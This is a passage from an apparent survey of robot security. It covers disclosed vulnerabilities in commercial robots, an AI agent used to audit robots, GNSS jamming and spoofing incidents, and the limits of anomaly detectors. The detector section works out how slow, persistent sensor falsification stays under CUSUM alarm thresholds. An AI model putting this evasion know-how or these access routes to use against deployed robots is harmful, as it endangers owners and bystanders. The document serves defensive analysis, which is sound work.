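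Industrial arms offer a better example of falsified observations. In 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues examined the controller of an ABB arm. One attack they described changes the calibration data that the controller uses to correct its sensor readings. The sensors still work properly, but the controller corrects their readings wrongly and the arm moves inaccurately. Another attack shows the operator false information about what the arm is doing. However, an intruder who could do either could also rewrite the arm's program.

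Some of the same researchers later studied motion servers, which are programs on an arm's controller that receive target positions from outside and can send measured positions back. According to *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker on the same local network could use flaws in these programs to run code on the controller. The problem affected arms from many manufacturers. Because a motion server handles both commands and readings, an attacker who takes it over could target both.

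In 2017, the consultancy IOActive audited more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws (IOActive, 2026). The manufacturers included Universal Robots, a leading maker of robot arms that work alongside people. Researchers later built demonstration ransomware for its arms. Ransomware only has to stop a robot from working until the owner pays, so it doesn't need control over what the robot observes.

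### Unitree's dogs and humanoids

Security researchers now often examine robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells relatively cheap four-legged and humanoid models. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects several of these robots to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone in Bluetooth range could gain root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby.

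A month later, Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng bought a Go2. Two days after it arrived, they found another way to break into it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws, both exploited through a feature that lets owners run their own small programs on the robot.

The first, CVE-2026-27509, involves the middleware. On firmware 1.1.7, the Go2 accepted such programs over DDS without checking who had sent them, and ran them as root. An attacker therefore needed access to the robot's network but no login. The attack failed on the consumer version of firmware 1.1.11, where Unitree had hidden the relevant channels, but still worked on the EDU version, which Unitree sells to people who want to program the robot. Laflamme expects the flaw to remain there because of what those customers need. A researcher may have bought the robot for its open message channels, even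 though they are a weakness in a security robot.

To exploit the second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, an attacker must alter the actions that the Go2's Android app stores on the owner's phone. The altered action runs on the robot when someone presses the assigned button on the controller. This is harder than sending a message over the network, but it worked on firmware 1.1.11, where the first attack no longer did. Unitree fixed the flaw in version 1.1.13 in February 2026, days before the researchers published their findings, and also tightened its review of programs that users upload to its marketplace.

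Both network attacks require the attacker to get onto the network first, so not just any passerby could control the robot, but getting on may only take a password. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Benn Jordan ran arbitrary commands on a Unitree robot dog once he had the Wi-Fi password. If a business shares one password among its staff, visitors and robots, a robot that gives access to everyone on the network is exposed to all of them.

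Laflamme then examined the G1 EDU, a humanoid, and in August 2026 disclosed two separate ways to get root on the computer that controls its walking. The first, CVE-2026-76639, requires a cable connection or access to the robot's own Wi-Fi (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and originally also relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service.

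*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the steps of the Bluetooth attack. The robot accepted the first contact without pairing, but the later steps required a secret key. Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether the robot belonged to that account. The key let the attacker into the robot's Wi-Fi setup, where a bug gave them root access. None of these steps involved a sensor, but the compromised computer runs the robot's cameras and speakers as well as its movement, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

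Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure. An attacker using the cloud route now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. It is less certain whether Unitree has fixed the robot's own software. The day after the disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version. Laflamme later said that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it. He showed that one infected G1 could infect another, but he tried this only with two robots in one room.

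### Sensor settings without a login

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. It is the only case here in which the official description explicitly mentions control over sensors. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app.

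The most serious flaw is a missing login. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch its cameras, control its movements and trigger the emergency stop. They could also "manage" its sensors, including lidar, GPS and RTK, a correction system that improves the accuracy of satellite positioning from meters to centimeters.

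An intruder who can manage a sensor cannot necessarily choose its readings. If the settings only switch sensors on or off, an intruder could use them to blind the robot. Switching off the lidar could also help someone who spoofs the satellite signal, since the robot would have less data to contradict the false position. If the settings include the source of the RTK corrections, an intruder might be able to shift the computed position without transmitting anything. INCIBE's description mentions neither possibility, and the same administration page lets an intruder steer the robot directly.

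The other two flaws affect the connection between the robot and its operator. With a modified app, an intruder could join a live session without the operator noticing. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the connection also has no cryptographic protection against tampering, so an attacker on the local network could intercept and change its traffic, then lock the operator out.

This last flaw suggests a use for false data that the experiments on learned policies don't cover. If a person is steering a robot by its camera, an attacker who could replace the video might get the operator to drive the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, and the robot's log would contain only genuine commands from the operator. INCIBE does not describe such an attack, and a believable false video that responds to the operator's steering would be difficult to produce. Taking over the robot is easier, but also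 more obvious.

INCIBE rates the missing login 8.7 out of 10 for severity. It assumes an attacker on a neighboring network who has no password and no help from the user, and it counts damage to the system's integrity as high. The rating doesn't distinguish between false sensor data and false motor commands, since both damage integrity. The usual ratings do not show which kind of data an attacker can reach. Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, has proposed a separate scoring system that takes physical safety into account.

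As of December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still quoted INCIBE's advisory as listing no solution. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), a record of an earlier flaw in the Vision 60 with a severity of 9.8, notes that people can connect to the robot over 4G as well as Wi-Fi. A mobile connection may let attackers reach a robot from much further away, but exploiting the flaws disclosed in 2026 requires access to the local network.

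### Vacuums that could command each other

A cloud service can give an attacker access to robots in other people's homes. Each connected Shark vacuum has a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the company's cloud. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and found that it could also be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The cloud checked that the sender was a Shark vacuum, but not whether it was allowed to control another one.

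The researcher tested this on two vacuums of his own. He could control the second remotely. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also watch the camera and read the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In one region he observed more than 1.5 million serial numbers over 24 hours, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. He observed these vacuums on the network but did not take them over. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the problem in its cloud in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

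The reported access let an intruder read the vacuum's camera and map data, though nobody reported being able to change it. Reading the data is enough to spy on a household, but the attacks on learned policies require both reading and changing it.

Attackers can also get into some household robots over Bluetooth. A GCVE entry on ECOVACS vacuums and mowers lists flaws that, in some combinations, gave an attacker within Bluetooth range or on the right network complete control. Some also gave access to cameras and microphones. ECOVACS has released fixes for the affected versions listed in the entry, but the entry's list of products is incomplete.

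### An AI system as auditor

Finding such flaws used to require expertise in both robotics and computer security. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that AI has removed this requirement. They gave CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, the names of three consumer robots and no technical documentation. CAI looked for the robots' network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, produced working attacks. A person supervised and guided the process.

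The assessments produced 38 flaws, of which the researchers rated 30 as critical or high in severity.

| Robot | Flaws | Main finding | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login; one set of credentials for the whole fleet | The mower's computer; commands and telemetry for 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 12 | No authentication over Bluetooth | Motor commands; customer data |
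| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | No authentication over Bluetooth; unsigned software updates | Movement and other commands; possibly the robot's own software |

Of the audited robots, the lawnmower offers an intruder the access closest to what the attacker has in the simulations. It runs ROS 2 and has a camera, lidar, satellite positioning and an IMU. An intruder with root access to its computer could probably read all of these sensors and replace their messages, though the researchers did not demonstrate this. They did confirm that they could publish commands to any mower in the fleet.

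The fleet-wide access was less useful for falsifying observations. The mowers sent their location to the company's server every 30 seconds, without encryption. Someone who altered these messages in transit could mislead the company or the owner's app about a mower's location, but not the mower's controller, which used its own sensors and did not receive the messages.

Attackers could reach the motors of the exoskeleton and the window cleaner directly. The researchers tried 16 kinds of command on the window cleaner, including movement commands. They warn that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot hangs on a window. They also found a possible error in the exoskeleton's software that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm it with a working attack. They likewise found two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws only by reading code.

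The claim about speed is less well supported than the list of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that such flaws would previously have taken months of specialized research to find, and estimate that CAI was three to five times faster than experts. But a separate human team reached similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. At the estimated ratio, CAI would have needed between 60 and 100 minutes, which saves useful time but far less than a reduction from months to hours. The researchers also note that their times are approximate and don't come from controlled measurements.

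Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells security for robots, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion that manufacturers need AI-based defenses. Another is from IOActive, which sells security testing. These interests don't make the flaws less real, and several were simple enough that an outsider could easily judge their seriousness. However, specialists guided the AI, so the study is stronger evidence that AI can speed up an expert's work than that a beginner could do the same work with it.

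General-purpose AI models have improved quickly since then. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported on December 2, 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software without hints. They had also found more than a hundred new bugs in one part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many robots. An attacker with such a model still has to reach the robot's network, but needs less help finding a way in from there.

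### What 1,134 records can measure

On the same day, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Its first analysis used data up to November 16. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these figures:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
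| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw that works over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

The first two rows leave 229 records, or about a fifth, which presumably require existing access to the computer, such as a program running on it. Only 255 of the 1,134 records are specific to robots, so at least 879 must concern drones, AI software or something else. The headline figure is therefore less informative about robots than it seems, and the third row is more useful to a robot's owner than the first.

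The share of records that list a flaw can differ from the share of robots that have it, because some records cover far more robots than others. The flaw in Shark's cloud may have affected hundreds of thousands of vacuums, while another record might describe a laboratory robot that sold a few dozen units. The records also don't show how many robots are on a network that a stranger can join. If a factory keeps its robot arms on an isolated network, even a flaw that needs no login may be out of an attacker's reach. These figures therefore help identify ways to gain access, but they don't give the chance, used in the earlier formula, that an attacker will gain it.

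The low number of recorded flaws that require physical contact is weak evidence that robots are safe from physical attacks. Researchers file a record when a product has a specific defect that the manufacturer could correct. Attacks that dazzle a camera or imitate a satellite signal rarely fit that format because they exploit how the sensor works, often on many products at once. Researchers may also see little point in reporting that a person with a screwdriver can open a robot and replace a sensor.

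The sample also depends on which robots researchers can afford and find interesting. Laflamme and Peng could buy a Go2 with their own money, but they could hardly have bought a car factory's welding line. Both also co-wrote the CAI study, and Alias Robotics had registered the two MiR flaws years earlier. A few people therefore produced much of the evidence in this section. If AI lets them examine more robots, the number of recorded flaws will rise even if robots become no less secure.

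The 49.8% figure for fixes is best read as a minimum, because a missing confirmation may mean that the flaw is still open, that the manufacturer fixed it quietly, or that nobody checked. Laflamme's uncertainty about the G1 firmware shows that whether a flaw has been fixed can stay unclear even when researcher and manufacturer cooperate. The corresponding figure for AI software was 90%.

The Robotic Hacking Community built the database with help from VicOne, a security company. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organize the associated Robotic Hacking Village. The counts may well be accurate, but the judgment that 81 flaws could seriously affect safety is more open to interpretation. The community stresses that this is its own analysis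 and not a list of proven attacks.

### Sensor data, movement or both

These audits give some support to *RIPA*'s claim that robots usually run without middleware protection. MiR's robots and the Go2 both trusted network messages without checking the sender. The audits and the database cannot show how common this is, because the robots were not chosen at random, but they do allow a comparison of what an attacker could reach after getting in. Most researchers did not test access to sensor data, so the entries for it below are partly based on what root or full control normally allows.

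| Robots | Access needed | Sensor data | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR mobile robots | The robot's network | Probably read and write | Yes |
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (2025) | Bluetooth range | Probably read and write | Yes |
| Unitree Go2 (2026) | The robot's network, or the owner's phone | Probably read and write | Yes |
| Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | The robot's network, or Bluetooth range plus a key from the cloud | Probably read and write | Yes |
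| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | The robot's internal Wi-Fi | Read the camera; manage sensors | Yes |
| Shark vacuums | The internet and another vacuum's certificate | Read the camera and map | Yes |
| ECOVACS vacuums and mowers | Bluetooth range or the right network | Probably read and write | Yes |
| Hookii lawnmower | The local network for root; the internet for commands | Probably read and write | Yes |
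| Hypershell exoskeleton | Bluetooth range | No access reported | Yes |
| HOBOT window cleaner | Bluetooth range | Read the position through the cloud | Yes |

In all ten cases, the attacker could control the robot's movement without falsifying an observation. Six probably also gave the attacker write access to sensor data, and the Vision 60 gave control over sensor settings. The objection that an intruder would simply command the motors therefore holds for all ten, unless the intruder wants to mislead an operator or get around a safety limit that depends on a sensor.

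Ten cases from a small group of researchers aren't enough to establish this as a general rule. Researchers look for complete control because it makes the most convincing demonstration and often earns the largest reward. Laflamme received $6,700 for his work on the G1. A flaw that only let someone falsify one distance sensor would probably attract less attention and might never be recorded separately.

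Audits of single robots can also miss sensors installed elsewhere in the building, such as the separate workspace camera in the system that Nagaraja and colleagues analyze. Someone who buys a robot and tests it at home won't have that camera to test.

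## Recorded incidents of sensor manipulation

Outside laboratories, people disrupt satellite receivers more often than any other navigation sensor. Ships and aircraft lose their position or compute a false one every day, mostly near war zones. Armed forces there interfere with satellite signals, often to protect themselves from drones and missiles.

Most of this interference isn't targeted. Jamming leaves a receiver without a position, and area-wide spoofing gives every receiver in a region a false one, including those on passing ships and airliners that the transmitter's operator may not care about. In a targeted attack, the attacker falsifies one vehicle's position to steer it along a chosen path, as the University of Texas group did with a yacht in 2013. Jamming and area-wide spoofing leave clear traces in traffic data, but there is much less evidence of targeted attacks.

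### Aircraft

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, uses data that aircraft record automatically to count losses of GNSS signals (those from GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts). According to IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, and was provisionally 57.1 in 2025. Some losses have non-malicious causes, such as solar storms, and the count doesn't cover spoofing, for which IATA is still developing a measure.

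Figures on spoofing come mainly from incident reports. From 2023 to 2025, jamming incidents rose by 67% and spoofing incidents by 193%, according to IATA figures in Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). The European Union's aviation safety agency counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, also cites an estimate that spoofing is 50 times as common as reported, which would mean about 300,000 incidents a year. If crews report so few cases, part of the recorded increase could reflect better reporting.

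Interference has also spread to places with no large war nearby. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a significant increase in signal loss since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

### Ships

Large ships continuously broadcast the position from their satellite receiver through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a ship whose receiver is spoofed broadcasts a false position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) used these broadcasts to look for spoofing worldwide. The study analyzed more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It flagged as implausible any position on land, any speed above 60 knots, and any position more than 5 km from where a Kalman filter predicted the ship would be. An episode counted only if at least 70%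 of a ship's positions over half an hour were implausible. The study then looked for areas where many ships had such episodes at the same time.

Researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes, and identified 31 areas of persistent anomalies. At least 22 of these showed strong evidence of spoofing, and 13 matched spoofing that others had already documented. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. In the Red Sea, their reported positions jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometers long and later jumped back.

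This is good evidence of area-wide spoofing, but it can't show whether anyone attacked individual ships. The method deliberately excludes anomalies that affect a single ship, which are often due to a faulty transmitter or a crew hiding its position. It also misses false shifts of less than 5 km. A repeat of the yacht experiment would probably not have appeared in the results.

The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 made GPS interference at sea much more common. *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, by Windward, a company that sells maritime tracking data, estimates 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Middle East Gulf. Windward also reports that in a single day, interference affected more than 1,100 ships there and made some appear to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Windward calls this jamming, but at least some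 of it was probably spoofing, because jamming causes gaps in a ship's track rather than a coherent false one, as Raymaker and colleagues note. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) identifies missile and drone strikes, rather than interference, as the main reason traffic through the strait collapsed.

### Who is transmitting

IATA calls militaries the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Attributing a particular incident is harder, because a position report contains the position the receiver computed but not the source of the false signal. Raymaker and colleagues therefore treat their explanations for particular areas as hypotheses.

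After interference hit Dutch aviation on November 9, 2026, RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) named a Russian naval vessel as the likely source, partly from an estimate of the ship's position. For interference over Stockholm later that month, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) gives two opinions, which could both be right. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. During the November interference, a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, but still landed on time from another direction. Nobody has shown that those responsible were targeting that flight.

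### Accidents

On May 14, 2026, a medical plane flew into a mountainside in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the Federal Aviation Administration had warned pilots in advance, so the source of the interference is certain. The cause of the crash is still unknown. According to the investigators' preliminary report, as described in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026), the air traffic controller guided the pilots by radar after they reported problems and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller allowed the jamming to resume. The plane crashed shortly afterward.

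The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, which is as much as the evidence supports. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) gives a likely reason for the jamming. The laboratory is Todd Humphreys's group, which carried out the drone and yacht experiments. Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands missile range, explains that the Army sometimes tests spoofing there and surrounds the range with jammers so that the false signals don't mislead civilian aircraft. If that happened in May, the jamming was meant to protect aircraft from spoofing, which is more dangerous.

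A year earlier, the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues cite reports that spoofing was the cause, and found the same pattern of false straight tracks at the same location five months before the accident. The ship therefore seems to have sailed into existing interference rather than been targeted.

Interference can also be part of a larger chain of events. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet had GPS problems on its way to Grozny, Russia, but damage from Russian air defenses caused the crash, which killed 38 people. President Putin acknowledged in 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane.

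### Drones over Ukraine and Iran

In the war in Ukraine, both sides try to defeat drones electronically on a huge scale. In 2023, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. Many of these losses don't involve false sensor data, because jamming cuts the radio link a pilot uses to steer a small attack drone and watch its video. Both armies have responded by flying drones on long fiber-optic cables, which jamming can't interrupt.

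Defenders can divert long-range drones that fly to programmed coordinates by falsifying their satellite position. In late November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones in one night. It reported shooting down 76, losing track of 95, and seeing five head toward Belarus. Ukraine credits electronic warfare for many of the drones it loses track of, but some may be cheap decoys that ran out of fuel, and the figures don't separate jamming from spoofing. It is also unclear whether anyone meant to send the five to Belarus or only wanted them away from their targets. An operator who shifts the apparent position of every drone in range by the same amount has some control over where they go, but less than one who steers a single drone and corrects its course.

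The best-known claim of a targeted attack concerns an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that Iran displayed largely intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* anonymously that Iranian specialists had first jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to autopilot. He said they then supplied false GPS positions, so that the drone landed in Iran while computing that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, saying that operators had lost control of the drone.

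The drone's condition fits the Iranian account, since an uncontrolled crash would probably have done more damage. However, a drone without a working control link might also have come down gently enough to survive. The attack Iran described would have been harder than the later experiments on civilian receivers, because American military aircraft can use encrypted GPS signals and inertial navigation. The attackers would have had to get around the encryption, perhaps by making the drone fall back on the civilian signal, and keep the false position consistent with the drone's motion sensors. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the question. If the engineer was right, this was a targeted attack on an aircraft that a major military had reason to protect.

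### Ships that aren't there

According to BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), attackers have broadcast false AIS signals that make nonexistent ships appear near a vessel's course, in order to get the crew to change course or speed in a way that suits the attackers.

The attackers thus tried to cause a particular maneuver with false data. But the guidance names no ship, date or attacker, and doesn't indicate whether any crew was fooled. The attack also targeted people, who can look out of the window or check the radar. An autonomous ship that trusted AIS might be easier to fool, and all the attacker would need to know about its policy is that it avoids collisions.

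Attackers in the same waters also used a simpler method, changing a ship's path by frightening its crew instead of falsifying its position. An August advisory from JMIC (2026), an information center for merchant shipping, described a tanker that turned back toward Dubai on August 2. Someone claiming to be from Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy had threatened it by radio, and the crew had reported a distant explosion.

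### Vacuums, cars and traffic cones

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American homes. Australia's ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse through one robot's speaker and chased a dog with another. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services and said it had found no sign that its own systems were breached. Researchers had previously shown that the PIN protecting the camera could be bypassed. The intruders watched the camera feed and sent commands. There is no sign that they falsified the robots' sensor data, and doing so would have made the attack harder.

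Criminals falsify sensor data to unlock cars, though not to steer them. In a relay theft, thieves extend the weak radio signal of a key inside a house so that the car outside registers the key as nearby and unlocks. The attack is targeted in the sense that the thieves choose the car and get the behavior they want. They don't need to know anything about the car's software except that a nearby key opens the door.

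Some drivers manipulate the sensor readings of their own cars. Driver-assistance systems often check for a hand on the steering wheel by measuring small forces on it, and a weight attached to the wheel can produce similar forces. The car then keeps driving when it should warn the driver or slow down. In 2018, the US road safety agency ordered a company to stop selling such a device for Teslas. Security research rarely treats the owner as the attacker, but an owner has unlimited physical access to the car and often a reason to get around a safety check.

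In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Cruise and Waymo driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. They published videos of themselves doing it, so there is little doubt about who was responsible. The cars' sensors correctly detected a real object, and the software stopped the car. The activists wanted the cars to stand still, so they did not need finer control.

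### What a missing record can mean

None of these incidents involved an optimized perturbation, a change calculated to exploit a particular learned policy. Perhaps the closest is Russia's practice of laying car tires on the wings of parked bombers, which satellite images revealed in 2023. An American military technology official later said the tires make it harder for image-recognition software to identify the aircraft. Like a printed patch, the tires change what a missile's camera would record and exploit a weakness of learned models. But they are meant to prevent recognition, not to control where the missile goes, and a person can think of using them without having a copy of the model.

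These incidents are not a systematic sample, so they can't establish that no one has used an optimized perturbation against a robot in the field. Even a thorough search of public records would leave room for doubt. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and each has an independent chance *q* of someone recognizing it and making it public. Then

chance that no attack is on record = (1 − q)ⁿ

There is a 3% chance that five attacks would leave no public record if half of all attacks became public, but a 37% chance that 100 attacks would leave none if only 1% did. How well an empty record indicates that few attacks have occurred therefore depends mostly on *q*, the share of attacks that become public, which nobody has measured.

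The value of *q* may be low. When a robot arm drops a part or a small car leaves its lane, the owner will usually suspect a bug and may never look for an attacker. A company that found proof of an attack might want to keep it from customers, and an army would have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Widespread jamming is harder to miss or hide because thousands of receivers record it at once.

It is also possible that there have been few attempts or none. Learned policies are fairly new outside laboratories, so attackers have had less time and fewer targets than with satellite receivers. Another reason, suggested by the recorded incidents, is that people who wanted to stop, divert or take over a machine usually had a simpler way. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise observe that real attackers prefer simple tricks to computing gradients. We can't infer from this what attackers would do if owners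 blocked the simpler methods.

### Motives and costs

The motives in these cases include money, convenience, protest, amusement and war. Most of the civilians involved spent little, on equipment such as a traffic cone or a jammer. In 2012, a driver in New Jersey used an illegal jammer to hide his company truck from his employer, and accidentally disturbed a satellite-based landing system at Newark airport. The US communications regulator proposed a fine of nearly $32,000, far more than such a device costs.

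Spoofing a single moving vehicle takes more resources, since the attacker has to follow it and keep adjusting the signal. States have those resources, and diverting a drone loaded with explosives or capturing a secret aircraft may justify using them. A thief who wants the contents of a delivery robot has little reason to spoof it, because stopping the robot and forcing it open is easier.

The relay thefts and steering-wheel weights show when civilians find it worthwhile to fake sensor data. In both cases, one simple reading determines whether the machine does something valuable, and an ordinary person can imitate that reading cheaply. A robot that unlocks its cargo box when its position matches the customer's address might create the same incentive. A robot arm that combines dozens of readings to close a drawer creates much less incentive.

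AI is making it easier to break into networks, which could help attackers who want to manipulate sensor data from inside the robot. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use automated hacking tools with cheap AI models. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

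In November, the FBI warned about one of these tools, Artex. According to Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it lets people with little technical skill attack many organizations at once, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The affected sectors include manufacturing and healthcare, both of which use robots. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI did not say who was behind them. Under an executive order, it now calls AI "super intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

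These warnings describe intruders who gain access and steal data, and are not evidence of attacks on robots. They do suggest that weaknesses like those in the Unitree and MiR robots will become easier for more people to find and exploit, which raises the chance of gaining access in the formula used earlier. But easier access doesn't give an intruder a reason to falsify observations, and according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

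## Tests of defenses: cross-checks, detectors and robust training

A robot's owner can't count on keeping every intruder off the network and every transmitter out of range. Many defenses are therefore designed to work even when false data reaches the software. Some compare sensor readings with what the robot could physically have done and raise an alarm when they don't match. Others change the policy so that false data has less effect on the robot's actions.

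### Checking readings against a model of motion

An anomaly detector usually begins with a prediction. If a robot was at 4.00 m and drove at 0.50 m/s for one second, it should now be at about 4.50 m. The *residual* is the difference between the reading and the prediction:

residual = reading − prediction

If the position sensor reports 4.53 m, the residual is 3 cm. Wheels slip and sensors are noisy, so a detector that reacted to every such difference would raise alarms all day. Many detectors instead keep a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the part of each residual that exceeds an allowance:

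S = max(0, previous S + |residual| − allowance)

The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. After a single bump, the small residuals that follow bring S back to zero, but a persistent excess keeps raising it.

Suppose the detector runs once per second with an allowance of 6 cm and a threshold of 20 cm, and an attacker adds a growing false shift to the position reading. Because each prediction starts from the last reported position, each residual equals the false shift added during that second, if we ignore noise.

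| False drift | Added to S each second | Alarm | False shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm/s | 44 cm | After 1 second | 50 cm |
| 20 cm/s | 14 cm | After 2 seconds | 40 cm |
| 10 cm/s | 4 cm | After 6 seconds | 60 cm |
| 5 cm/s | Nothing | Never | 3 m after a minute, and still growing |

A controller that relies on the reading steers to correct the false shift, as the corridor robot did in the first section. A drift of 5 cm/s puts the robot about 3 m off course after a minute without triggering an alarm.

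Whatever pattern the attacker chooses, the false shift that can build up in n seconds without an alarm is at most

allowance × n + threshold

In this example, that is 3.8 m in one minute and 36.2 m in ten. The detector catches large, fast deception and limits the speed of slow deception, but it doesn't limit the total.

A smaller allowance would slow the attacker further but cause more false alarms. Limiting the total shift requires a reference that doesn't drift and that the attacker can't move, such as a marker at a known place on a wall. If the robot checks its position against a marker every 20 seconds, the largest hidden shift in the example is 1.4 m. Wheel encoders can't replace the marker, because they drift too.

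### Detectors on drones and rovers

In 2018, Choi and colleagues introduced a detector based on control invariants, which are regular relationships between a vehicle's commands and its motion. The detector learns these relationships from recorded trips, predicts how the vehicle should respond, and adds up the errors over a short time window. In one setting, it raises an alarm when the errors in sideways tilt total more than 91 degrees within 2.6 seconds. Other detectors use the residuals that a Kalman filter already computes.

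Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, tested both kinds on a real drone, a real rover and simulated vehicles. Small, persistent falsifications got past both. On 50 m missions, the real drone ended up an average of 11 m off course without raising an alarm. In simulation, the deviation was 30 m on a 100 m mission and more than 100 m on a 5 km mission. These figures suggest that the deviation grew much more slowly than the distance, although the paper describes the growth as almost linear.

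The detectors have to tolerate wind, friction and sensor noise, so they missed these attacks. The models' predictions were also less accurate in some phases of flight, which requires a looser threshold. Even without changing the data, an attack that delayed readings from time to time made the rover's missions take over 50% longer and the drones' over 30% longer.

*Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) extended the tests to eight vehicles, three of them real. The largest deviation over 5 km rose to more than 160 m. In the 2019 tests, the attacker's code ran on the vehicle and altered the data in software. Those tests are good evidence of what the detectors miss but don't show that someone with a loudspeaker could produce such precisely controlled errors.

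A more accurate model allows a lower threshold, so a hidden attack has to proceed more slowly. The bound from the example still applies, with smaller numbers. Quinonez and colleagues presented one such defense, SAVIOR, in 2020. It combines nonlinear equations of motion with a cumulative sum, and they tested it on aerial and ground vehicles.

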